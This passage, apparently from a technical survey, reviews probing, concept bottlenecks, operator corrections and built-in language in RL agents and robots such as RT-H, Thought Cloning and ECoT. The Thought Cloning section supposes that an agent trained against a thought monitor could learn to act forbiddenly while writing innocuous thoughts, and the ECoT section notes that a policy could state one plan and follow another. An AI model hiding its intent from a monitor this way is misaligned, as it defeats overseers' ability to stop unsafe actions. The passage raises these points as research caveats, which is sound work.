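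The researchers also examined the probe's largest errors. In all 12 cases where it favoured White too strongly, White could capture Black's queen. They found that some facts were easy to decode early in the network and much harder to decode later, so a tester who probes only the last layer may miss them.

Even a selective probe can't show that the agent uses the decoded information. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected a different fact that usually accompanies the intended one. Changing the position on the board doesn't always separate the two. For example, if moving a queen would expose its king to check, there may be no way to protect the queen without putting the king in check.

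In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probing with tests of behaviour. They studied AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. One concept they probed for was the bridge, a pair of pieces that a player can connect in two ways, so the opponent can't block both. They also built positions that the agent could win only by making the right connection. By the end of training, it passed these tests for every pattern that helps a player connect.

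But an agent could also have passed by learning to interrupt any chain that was about to win. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether mistakes in representing a pattern led to mistakes in using it.

### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for decoding after training. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned from reward and had no built-in language channel or model of the game.

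The researchers guessed that the agent might plan using two facts about each square: the direction, if any, from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction, if any, in which it will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that each layer holds for a square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

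To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. Each probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. They added these vectors to the agent's internal values $g$ at selected squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

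The table covers 200 levels of each kind. The rates above chance use the compliance formula, with the random vectors' success rate as chance.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe / random | Above chance | Box's route: probe / random | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 92% | 56.2% / 31.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 86% | 72.7% / 30.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 98% | 80.6% / 4.1% | 80% |

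This is better causal evidence than many built-in readouts have. When the researchers changed the decoded directions, the agent acted in line with what those directions meant. But the rates above chance are rough because the random vectors' success varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Changing the internal values can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself, a risk that McGrath and colleagues mention. The method also depended on a good guess about what to look for.

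### Readable copies and descriptions in words

Some post hoc methods don't need such a guess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers found chess concepts in AlphaZero without labels. They taught the concepts to another network, then to four leading grandmasters, using puzzles because the concepts had no names. A built-in list could not have included these concepts, since nobody knew about them before training.

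Another method, policy distillation, trains a second model to copy an agent's actions. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) applies this method with concepts. A readable copy shows how it makes its own decisions, but the original may reach the same decisions in a different way. An agent that follows the mat and a copy that follows the key would agree in 98% of episodes, so a tester has to compare them in scenes where the mat and key are apart. If the builder deploys the copy instead of the original, the copy's concepts become a built-in readout and need the same five tests.

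The newest tools describe a network's internal values in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about the internal values of another model. The training tasks include answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting nearby words. The trained model is usually a fine-tuned copy of the one it describes, so the approach is hard to apply to a small game-playing network, which can't write, but it might suit robot policies built on language models.

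Fluent answers from these tools need checking:

- Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that current oracles give vague answers and make things up. An oracle may also work out what text the other model was reading and answer from that, which makes its answers hard to evaluate.
- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the internal values contain from what an oracle can put into words. A missing answer therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.
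- *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a related tool to describe how fine-tuning had changed several models, each associated with a different word. For one type of model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for which it was the wrong word.

Oracles don't normally give a confidence level with their answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to estimate one by having oracles look for a secret word. When the tester could list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free text, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best estimate. These methods estimate whether an answer is right about the internal values, but a correct answer may still describe something that the model doesn't use.

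### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to compare a built-in readout with decoding after training on the same reinforcement learning task. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Koh and colleagues found that networks trained to predict concepts did so more accurately than probes, but this doesn't show which readout better explains the decision. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies concept layers added to already trained classifiers and shows that good task performance doesn't guarantee that the layer has captured the intended concepts.

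A fair experiment could use the room with the key and the mat:

1. Place the mat on the same side as the key in 98% of training episodes. Train several strict concept-bottleneck policies, several with a bypass, and several unconstrained baselines.
2. Give each method the same number of concept labels. The bottlenecks use them in training, and the probes use them afterwards.
3. Use each readout to predict what its agent will do if someone moves the key, the mat or both. Allow interventions on the concept values and on the decoded directions, with the same number of trials for each.
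4. Move the objects and count the correct predictions. Compare agents that earn similar rewards, since a weak agent may be easier or harder to predict.
5. Fit probes to the bottleneck agents too. Otherwise, a difference could come from the agents and not from the method of reading them.

If the built-in readouts predict the altered scenes better than probes of the unconstrained agents do, they deserve more trust for this kind of task. If the probes do equally well, a built-in channel would need another justification, such as the ability to correct the agent.

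For now, the choice between a built-in channel and post hoc decoding depends on what someone needs to know. A built-in channel can show what the agent would do if a listed value were different. If the network has no bypass and its values don't leak, those values fully determine the action. Post hoc decoding can show whether an existing agent represents something, including facts nobody thought to list before training. With an intervention, it can also show whether the agent uses that information, but not that nothing else influenced the decision.

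An agent with a bypass needs both the built-in readout and decoding after training. Its log contains only what went through the language channel, so a tester who finds a compliance rate of 50% can tell that something else often decides the action, but not what. The tester can hold the message fixed and probe the executor's hidden state for likely candidates, such as the position of the mat, then change the decoded position to the other side of the room while leaving the message and the scene alone. If the agent then heads for that side, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, it has been following the mat.

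## Correcting an agent by editing its instructions or concepts

People can correct an agent's mistakes by overwriting an instruction or a concept value, if doing so changes what the agent does. Suppose the key-and-door agent writes "open the door" before it has the key. A person replaces the sentence with "fetch the key", and the agent goes to get it. The agent will probably make the same mistake in the next episode, because the edit changed that one decision but not the network's weights.

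Such an override is momentary, and someone has to repeat it whenever the fault comes back. For a lasting repair, the builder also has to retrain the part of the agent that produced the wrong entry:

1. Compare the log with the scene and find the wrong entry.
2. Overwrite it and leave the rest of the agent alone.
3. Watch what the agent does next. If its behaviour improves, the fault was probably in the instructor or the concept predictor. If it doesn't, the lower level may lack the skill or may be ignoring the entry.
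4. Store the observation together with the corrected entry.
5. Retrain the instructor or concept predictor on the stored corrections, mixed with its original training data so that it keeps its other abilities.

The stored examples don't need to include actions. If the lower level already responds well to the right entry, the upper level only has to learn when to produce that entry.

### Typed corrections in RT-H

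In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried the whole procedure on a robot that does kitchen tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios. At each step, a vision-language model writes a short "language motion", such as "move arm forward", then predicts the movement from that phrase, the overall command and the camera image. A program wrote more than 2,500 training phrases by naming the largest components of each recorded movement. People had labelled the movements less reliably, partly because the camera angle misled them about direction.

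These phrases are specific enough for a person to correct small mistakes, but they don't specify the exact movement. "Move arm left" means carrying a packet to a point above a bowl in one task and fitting a lid onto a jar in another.

An operator corrects the robot by pressing a key and typing a new phrase, which replaces the model's predicted phrase as an input to the movement stage. The screen can also show the predicted phrase. At regular intervals, the operator decides whether to change the typed phrase, keep it or hand control back to the model.

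The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, keeping only those that ended in success. They retrained the model to write the corrected phrases, and each correction appeared in training about 50 times as often as an ordinary example. Because the same network writes the phrases and predicts the movements, retraining could also have changed how the robot moved. To limit that change, they kept the original phrase and movement examples in the training data.

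For comparison, they corrected RT-2, a similar model without language motions, by taking over the robot with virtual-reality controls. Each success rate below comes from 80 trials.

| Model | What it learned from the corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Phrases only | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Phrases and movements | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2 | Movements from remote control | 25% | 13% |

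With 80 trials, chance probably doesn't explain the rise from 40% to 63%, but it could explain the fall from 25% to 13%. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the remote-controlled movements were too unlike those in RT-2's training data. A typed phrase avoids this problem because the robot's own movement stage still produces the movement. Those movements can be imperfect, which is probably why it was better not to train on them. The version trained on them sometimes almost stopped moving after grasping the jar's lid.

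RT-H succeeded nearly every time when a person corrected it live. So the movement stage could do the tasks when given the right phrases, and most of the failures came from wrong phrases.

### Spoken corrections in Yell At Your Robot

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, let people speak to a two-armed robot in ordinary sentences, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". In the notation used earlier for instructors and executors, their rule for an override is

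$$\pi(a \mid o) = \begin{cases} E(a \mid m_{\text{user}}, o) & \text{if a person intervenes} \\ E(a \mid m_I, o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m_{\text{user}}$ is the person's command and $m_I$ is the instructor's most probable one. The instructor normally picks a new command every four seconds. A person who wants to intervene says "stop" and then gives the correction. The system stores that command with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time. The researchers later fine-tune the instructor on these examples and the original data, with the executor frozen. They went through this cycle two or three times per task.

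The table gives the success rates for successive stages of each task before any correction. For the plate, the second figure is the share of 12 sticky sweets that the robot wiped off. Gains are in percentage points and vary by stage.

| Task | Before | Stored corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two and three items into a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 2,028 | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
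| Adding one, two and three ingredients to a trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 292 | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Preparing and cleaning a plate | 85%, 60% | 348 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The paper's introduction describes live corrections as raising performance "from 15% to 50%", but those figures appear to be the smallest and largest gains in the table, not success rates before and after correction. Each evaluation had only 20 trials, so a gain of 15 percentage points means three more successes.

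The instructor seldom issued corrections before fine-tuning, although its training data contained some. Afterwards, it wrote things like "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt to grasp an object. The executor already had these skills because the researchers had watched trial runs, noted what they wished they could tell the robot, and recorded demonstrations of those movements. They also cut the part of each demonstration that led up to a correction, so that the robot wouldn't learn to imitate the mistake.

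Even with a person choosing the commands, the robot was far from perfect and not much better than after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the executor. In RT-H, the instructor was the weaker part. Because this differs between systems, live corrections are a useful way to decide what to train next. If they bring success close to 100%, the builder should retrain the instructor; otherwise, the executor probably needs more training.

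### Overwriting concepts in a game of tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested overriding concepts momentarily in their game of tag. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or last until time runs out. Each team of attackers sweeps along the left or right side or moves at random, and the concept "strategy" records which. With two players on each side, the five concepts (strategy, tagging range, target, orientation and distance) take up 13 numbers.

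A program that knew the correct values made the overrides, replacing every wrong value at every time step. The table gives the defenders' win rates for a strict policy with all five concepts and for a policy with three concepts and an extra unlabelled channel.

| Game | Strict, no overrides | Strict, with overrides | Extra channel, no overrides | Extra channel, with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
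| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

Only the rise from 25% to 95% was statistically significant. In simulation, the concept predictor made few serious mistakes, so there was little to correct. The robots turned and accelerated differently from the simulated players, and a tagged robot had to drive off the field instead of vanishing. On the robots, the strict policy got the strategy wrong 53% of the time, up from 7% in simulation, and the target wrong 92% of the time, up from 20%. Guessing between two opponents would be wrong only half the time, so the predictor was consistently choosing the wrong one.

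The corrected robots won more often than the corrected players in simulation, probably because real attackers are slower and easier to tag. Without overrides, the strict policy won less often on the robots than a policy with no concepts, which won 35% of its games by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever the attackers did.

On the robots, overriding concepts didn't help the policy with the extra channel. The researchers suspect that the channel carried errors caused by the move from simulation, which nobody could overwrite. But this policy also had no concepts for orientation and distance, so the most useful corrections were unavailable. When the researchers overwrote only the other three concepts in the strict policy, it won just 20% of its games.

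### When a partial correction makes things worse

That 20% is below the 25% the strict policy achieved without correction. The next table gives its results in the game with two players on each side.

| Concepts overwritten | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| Orientation and distance | 78% | 80% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
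| All five | 84% | 95% |

In simulation, two of the partial corrections also gave a lower win rate than no correction. On the robots, correcting only orientation and distance worked better than also correcting range and target.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each robot result comes from 20 games, so the difference between 25% and 20% is one game, and between 80% and 60% is four. The drops of two and five points in simulation are also small for roughly 100 games. The researchers don't report a significance test for partial corrections. The evidence that orientation and distance matter most on the robots is much stronger.

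The researchers offer two explanations for the 60%. Correcting range and target made the predictor worse at recognising the strategy, perhaps because the defenders then moved differently and met different situations. Correcting only orientation and distance also led to more collisions, which made it easier to tag opponents.

Correcting only one of two mistakes can also do harm if they cancel out. Suppose a camera has shifted, so an agent's concept predictor places both the agent and a key one column too far to the right. The agent is in column 2 and the key in column 5, but the predictor outputs 3 and 6. The agent still walks the right distance because it uses the difference between the two positions. If someone corrects only the key's position, the difference becomes 2, and the agent stops one column short.

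Training can create the same dependence. The action predictor in the game of tag learned from predicted concept values, including their usual mistakes, so correcting only some of the values may give it a combination that did not occur in training. If the predicted values also leak useful information, overwriting them removes that information.

None of these overrides changed the policy's weights. A builder could make the repair last by recording the correct values during games with the robots and retraining the concept predictor on them. The researchers did not try this, but it would be more practical than having a person check 13 numbers at every time step.

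### Which concept to correct first

A person who can correct only a few values needs to know which to correct first. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of ordering corrections. On bird photographs, starting with the concepts whose values were most uncertain halved the classification error after 12 corrections per image. Correcting concepts in random order took 43 corrections to achieve the same reduction.

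The gap was smaller when they corrected whole groups of related concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. To halve the error, they then had to correct 7 of the 28 groups when they started with the most uncertain ones, and 11 when they chose groups at random.

Another method estimates how much a correction would change the output. For an agent's yes-or-no concept with predicted probability $\hat c_i$, the score would be

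$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\pi_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \pi) + \hat c_i\, D(\pi_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the current action probabilities, and $\pi_{c_i=0}$ and $\pi_{c_i=1}$ are the probabilities after setting the concept to "no" or "yes". $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

In the locked-door example, the values for "carrying the key" (0.9) and "door open" (0.1) are equally uncertain. The door has the higher score, about 0.28 compared with 0.03 for the key, because finding it open would change the best action from operating the door to walking through it, so a person should check the door first. On photographs of skin diseases, this score did better than every method except one that needs the correct answers in advance, though it beat random choice by less than the best method did on birds.

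Shin and colleagues also found several conditions that made corrections less useful or even harmful:

- Corrections worked best when the final part of the classifier had trained on correct concept values. With the other training methods, corrections raised the error on the skin photographs. For an agent, training the action predictor this way would leave it less prepared for uncorrected mistakes.
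- Setting a concept to "no" because it wasn't visible did serious damage. On bird photographs where every concept was already right, this practice raised the error to more than seven times its original level. An agent that can't see behind a wall presents the same temptation, so an editing tool needs a way to leave a value alone.
- In artificial data with half of the relevant concepts missing from the list, the error was still about 13% after people's corrections would have run out, with every listed concept set to its correct value. With a complete list, it fell to zero.

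The researchers also got better results when they shared a fixed number of corrections across many images and used more of them on the difficult ones. For an agent, this suggests reserving corrections for moments when an important value is uncertain. But correcting an agent, unlike correcting a classifier, changes what it sees next, so the best order of corrections for one image may not be the best for an episode. Choosing decision-relevant concepts from the start should also help, since overwriting a concept that the action doesn't depend on won't change the action.

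### Reading an agent's thoughts to stop or redirect it

A person or program can also use the agent's language to intervene before a mistake happens. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to write a "thought" at each step and use it to choose an action. The agent carries out missions, such as finding a purple box, in a grid of nine rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors. It learned by imitating a million episodes from a program that solves these missions. The researchers turned the program's internal plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore", so the agent did not learn from human thoughts.

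They then declared certain behaviours unsafe and stopped the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it was about to perform one. In separate tests, they forbade touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission asked for. This eliminated almost all unsafe behaviour in each test, including the last, where the ban conflicted with the agent's task. The method needs no retraining, so an operator can change the rules after the agent is trained.

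Stopping an agent by monitoring its thoughts works only if the agent states what it is going to do. Hu and Clune checked this by measuring how often a thought declared an action, such as picking something up, before the agent did it. The score was nearly perfect, even on missions much harder than those in training. But the agent had learned only from demonstrations in which the thoughts matched the actions. If a builder later trained it on reward with the monitor on, thoughts that triggered a stop would reduce its reward, and it could learn to pick up a forbidden object while writing something else.

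Stopping the agent also leaves the mission unfinished. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues instead correct an unsafe thought before a language-model agent acts on it. They argue that blocking the action can come too late and that ending the whole task is too coarse.

Hu and Clune's agent also responded to replacement thoughts, and it was close to perfect on even the hardest missions when the solving program supplied them. Its errors therefore came mainly from the thoughts it generated itself, much as RT-H's came mainly from its phrases.

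The thoughts also helped the researchers fix the training method. An early version did well in training but kept switching between wrong plans when tested. The researchers saw from the log that the part that chose actions had always received correct thoughts during training, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. Switching suddenly to the agent's own thoughts partway through training produced too much nonsense, but gradually replacing the correct thoughts with the agent's own solved the problem.

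### When an edit doesn't work

Editing the text may not change an agent's actions if its executor also receives other inputs. In RT-H and *Thought Cloning*, the executor also sees the scene and the overall task when it chooses an action. Both agents responded well to new text in these tests, but a builder should measure compliance before relying on overrides. An emergency stop should cut off the actions directly, so that it works even if the executor doesn't follow the text.

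Sometimes the executor follows a correction poorly because it hasn't had the right training. RT-H could follow some phrases that were unusual for a task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close. At other times, an operator would type "move arm left" and the arm would overshoot the bowl. Such errors were rare on familiar tasks and more likely on unfamiliar ones. When they happen, typing more corrections can take longer than controlling the arm by hand.

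An edit can contradict the agent's other values even when the new value is right. Suppose the agent's "object in front" concept has values of 0.8 for a door and 0.1 for a key, and someone sets the key to 1 without changing the door. The values now add up to more than 1, which never happened in training, and the agent may still try to operate a door. An editing tool should replace all of a concept's values together and warn the user about conflicts with other concepts.

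The vocabulary may also lack a word for the fault. RT-H's phrases describe directions and the gripper, so an operator can't tell it to grasp a handle or move slowly. In the game of tag, the concepts describe only the opponents, so if two defenders are about to collide, an operator has no value for a teammate's position to correct. The builder then has to change the list and retrain, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong when they removed the opponent's paddle from the list. A record of what operators wanted to change but couldn't is a good source of new entries.

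Even a successful round of retraining can introduce a fault. RT-H got worse at one of its eight tasks, placing a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It often grasped the packet, then kept writing "close gripper". The researchers suspect that this phrase was slightly too common in the corrections and suggest adding "move arm up" as the next step. A builder should therefore retest every task after each round, including those nobody corrected.

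An explanation head doesn't allow any of these edits, because the agent doesn't use the head's sentences to choose its actions. A monitor could read the sentences and stop the agent, but it would miss any action the head failed to describe. Retraining the head on corrected sentences might improve the explanations without correcting the agent's behavior.

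## What built-in language costs in performance, speed and labels

Readable words make an agent easier to correct, but they can lower its reward, slow it down and require a lot of labelling. The clusters in *Prism* made a Breakout agent play no better than random. Words can also help an agent learn, as in HAL, whose instructions let it solve tasks from images that an agent without them couldn't.

Suppose two networks receive the same observations, and one of them has to act through a strict language channel. A large enough unconstrained network could copy anything the constrained one does, so the best constrained policy, with reward $J^*_C$, can't beat the best unconstrained one, with reward $J^*_U$. But training rarely finds the best policy. If training falls short of it by $d_C$ and $d_U$, the measured difference is

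$$J_C - J_U = (d_U - d_C) - (J^*_U - J^*_C)$$

The first bracket is positive when language makes a good policy easier to find, as when HAL's instructor makes ten decisions instead of 50 pushes. The second is the reward lost because the channel can't carry information the task requires, and it is never negative. Longer training tends to shrink the first bracket but doesn't change the second. An agent with language may therefore lead early and fall behind later, so a builder should compare agents with and without language at several points in training.

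### Choosing a fair baseline

The unconstrained baseline needs the same data, computing power and supervision. Supervision is the easiest to overlook. In an invented example, an unconstrained agent scores 75 and a concept-bottleneck policy trained with 10,000 labels scores 80, so the bottleneck seems to be free. A third agent has no bottleneck but learns to predict the same labels through an extra output, and it scores 90. Then

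$$80 - 75 = (80 - 90) + (90 - 75)$$

The labels raised performance by 15 points, and the bottleneck lowered it by 10. The third agent is easy to build because it is an ordinary agent with an extra head, like the flat agent that Ahuja and colleagues used.

A comparison of agents should count any practice the executor had before the instructor started learning if it claims equal data, and both pretraining and the computation done before each action if it claims equal computing power.

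The table gives a main comparison from each study described earlier that had a suitable baseline.

| Study | Task | Baseline | Difference with language | Extra supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (HAL) | Arranging objects, from images | No instructor | Solved three tasks; baseline solved none | Program that checks sentences |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Reaching an apple in a 3D room | Flat agent that predicted the sentences | Learned the hard tasks; baseline did not | None |
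| Sharma and colleagues | Household subtasks | Flat agent | +28 points | Written instructions |
| Hu, Gong and colleagues | MiniRTS | Imitation without instructions | +17 points | 76,045 human instructions |
| *π0.5* | Household jobs | Same model, no written subtask when running | Slightly better | None |
| Belkhale and colleagues (RT-H) | Kitchen tasks | RT-2 | +15 points | Phrases generated from movements |
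| Zabounidis and colleagues | Tag, two against two | No concepts | +64 points in simulation, −10 on robots | Five concepts, including whom to chase |
| Delfosse and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Deep agent | Level or ahead in eight, slightly behind in one | Object positions from game memory |
| Grupen | Small grid games | PPO | None at low concept weights; large losses at high ones | Values for every concept |
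| *Prism* | Breakout | Agent before clustering | −14.8 reward per life | None |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Odd one out, 3D | No explanations | +63 points | Sentences from the simulator |
| Nasir and colleagues | 60 grid tasks | PPO | Better on about 21, level on the rest | Description at every step |
| Foutter and colleagues | Driving | Reward for path accuracy only | Path error about 4% larger | Consistency labels from Gemini |

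Most of the gains came with extra labels that the baseline didn't get, so they may be due to the labels. The baseline got the same labels in only two cases, the apple tasks and the household robot, and acting through the words showed a large benefit only in the apple tasks.

The table omits LICORICE because its percentages are relative to an agent that also acts through concepts. No standard benchmark seems to compare concept-bottleneck policies with fair unconstrained baselines.

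### What the labels cost

The work needed to label data depends on who or what supplies the labels. Collecting the MiniRTS instructions took nearly 2,900 hours of human play, counting both players. A simulator can label every concept at every step. Without a simulator, it is more practical to use a few hundred or a few thousand labels, as LICORICE does.

Robot researchers increasingly get their training text from pretrained models. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) labelled 2.5 million steps of robot recordings this way in seven days. One model described each scene, another found the objects, and a program named the movements. Google's Gemini then wrote a plan and explained each step. This is much cheaper than human annotation.

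### Robots that write before they move

Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) trains a vision-language-action model to write a text before every action. The text restates the task, then gives a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and finally the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image.

In 314 trials per policy, split between two camera angles, ECoT succeeded 66% of the time from a familiar angle and 64% from an unfamiliar one. The same base model, trained on the same recordings without the text, succeeded 44% and 30% of the time. A version that generated text only about subtasks succeeded 48% of the time from both angles, so most of the gain at the familiar angle came from the more detailed text about movements and positions.

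Zawalski and colleagues describe the reasoning as the only difference between ECoT and the base model. However, the labels also gave ECoT knowledge from the models that produced them. A baseline with equal supervision would learn from the same text but not write it out before acting.

The text sometimes helped the researchers find a fault. When one robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its text showed it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. The text and actions usually matched, but the researchers caution that a policy could write one plan and follow another.

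ECoT's main drawback is that it is slow, because it produces about 350 tokens per action, one after another, compared with seven for the base model. Keeping the high-level text fixed for five steps made it 24% faster. Running two copies, one to update the plan and one to act, made it 40% faster but doubled the computing power required. Neither change lowered success in a test of 25 trials, which is too few to detect a small loss.

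### Reusing text to save time

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, sped up the same kind of robot without retraining it. In 1,110 recorded episodes, they found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next. Ordinary ECoT writes each part of the text after reading the parts before it:

$$r_i^t \sim P(r_i \mid o_t, r_1^t, \dots, r_{i-1}^t)$$

Here $r_i^t$ is part $i$ of the text at time $t$, and $o_t$ covers the current image and command. Fast ECoT uses the earlier parts from the previous time step instead:

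$$r_i^t \sim P(r_i \mid o_t, r_1^{t-1}, \dots, r_{i-1}^{t-1})$$

The model can now write all the parts in parallel, which ideally cuts the delay from the sum of their writing times to the longest single one. An asynchronous version saves more time by sending the action, which is only about seven tokens long, as soon as it is ready, while the model writes the rest of the text in the background.

The table shows average success rates and the delay per action on the same type of graphics card. The compressed version stores the model's weights with less precision.

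| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: delay | Real robot: success | Real robot: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 70.3% | 5.0 s | 64.0% | 5.6 s |
| ECoT, compressed | 75.3% | 2.2 s | 62.2% | 2.4 s |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0% | 2.2 s | 63.3% | 2.5 s |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% | 0.7 s |

Compressing the model saved as much time as writing the parts of the text in parallel. Letting the robot act before it finished the text gave the shortest delays, but the robot could still choose only about 1.4 actions per second. Duan and colleagues don't compare these versions with a robot that writes no text, so we can't tell from their results whether the text was worth the remaining delay.

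Reusing text also makes the log harder to interpret. An action at time $t$ depends on text written for an earlier image, and text stamped $t$ may have appeared too late to affect it. A builder should record the exact text given to the model for each action.

To measure how much the actions depend on the text, the researchers made the model answer early. They stopped it after the first $i$ parts, asked for an action $A_i$, and measured its distance from the action $A$ chosen after the full text:

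$$\text{AF}_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

This measure adds up the differences between the two actions' components. A large value suggests that the missing text mattered. Fast ECoT scored about the same as ordinary ECoT for most parts, while the asynchronous version generally scored lower, so its actions seem to depend less on the text.

The distance was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning, which suggests that it often chose nearly the same action without reasoning first. Duan and colleagues think this is because the base model had learned to act without text before they fine-tuned it. If so, some of the larger distances after partial text may come from interrupting the model at an unfamiliar point. The test only shortens the text, so it can't show whether the robot would follow different text.

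### Training on text without writing it

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of learning from text separately from the effect of writing it at run time. They trained three versions of the policy in addition to those described earlier. The first used reasoning dropout, which randomly leaves out the text in some training examples so that the policy can also act without it. The second received the text as input during training but never had to predict it. The third had meaningless tokens in place of text, to test whether the extra computation alone would help.

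| Training | Text at run time | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full ECoT | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Text first, then actions | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Text as input only | No | 70.3% | not tested |
| Meaningless tokens | No | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

In simulation, reasoning dropout kept 98% of ECoT's gain over the policy trained only on actions. On the real robot it kept 37%, while learning the text first kept 70%. Each policy had about 111 real trials, so the eight-point gap between full ECoT and learning the text first could be due to chance. The 17-point gap between full ECoT and dropout is less likely to be.

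The researchers suspect that the simulated tasks were repetitive enough for the policy to memorize the information the text would have provided. On the real robot, the dropout policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when it didn't generate text. The meaningless tokens lowered success by nearly four points, so extra computation doesn't explain ECoT's gain.

The paper's claimed threefold speed-up comes from comparing a policy without text to ECoT running on a faster graphics card with optimised software. When both ran on the same card without those optimisations, ECoT chose 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second and the policy without text chose three to four, roughly nine times as many.

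These results weaken the case that the text causes the robot's actions. If a policy does just as well without writing any text, its success is not evidence that it needs the text, though it might still use the text when it is there.

### Hiding the text from the action

*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) compares the three policies needed for a fair baseline. Each has a vision-language model and a separate part that produces the movements. The first never trains on text. The second reads its text before it acts. The third, TacitVLA, learns to write the same text, but its action part can't read what it writes for the current step.

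The table gives success rates, except for driving, where it gives the simulator's overall score. The delays are for the two policies trained on text.

| Benchmark | No text | Text hidden | Text read | Delay, hidden | Delay, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tasks | 79.0% | 89.5% | 86.7% | 127 ms | 220 ms |
| Long tasks that need memory | 60.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 169–171 ms | 236–294 ms |
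| Altered household tasks | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 147 ms | 495 ms |
| Driving | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% | 127 ms | 269 ms |

Learning to write the text raised results by 5.3 points on the household tasks and 6.1 points on the driving tasks. Letting the action part read the text changed either result by less than one point. The model writes the current text from information the action part already has, so reading it takes extra computation without providing new facts.

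In the first two benchmarks, the policies trained on text also use it as memory. Each keeps a list of its past subtasks, and its later actions depend on that list. In one task, the robot has to press a button a set number of times, and the number of presses so far appears only in the list. TacitVLA succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the policy without text. This task accounts for nearly all of the 17-point gain in the second row.

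Memory text needn't slow the robot down either, because TacitVLA writes each new entry while the robot is moving. Its delay is

$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{write}} - T_{\text{move}})$$

On the counting tasks, writing takes 93 milliseconds and the movement lasts 800 milliseconds, so writing adds no delay. These tasks are a promising use for a readable channel because the text holds information the camera no longer shows. A tester could change the count in the text and check whether the robot presses the button a different number of times.

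These findings may not generalize far. In Chen and colleagues' real-robot tests, the robot did better when it wrote text, perhaps because it met a wider variety of objects and instructions. All these policies also learned by imitation, so the findings may not hold for agents that learn from reward.

Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could still write out its reasoning during a movement to make driving easier to interpret. If the text doesn't serve as memory, it would have the same limits as an explanation head's output.

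### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

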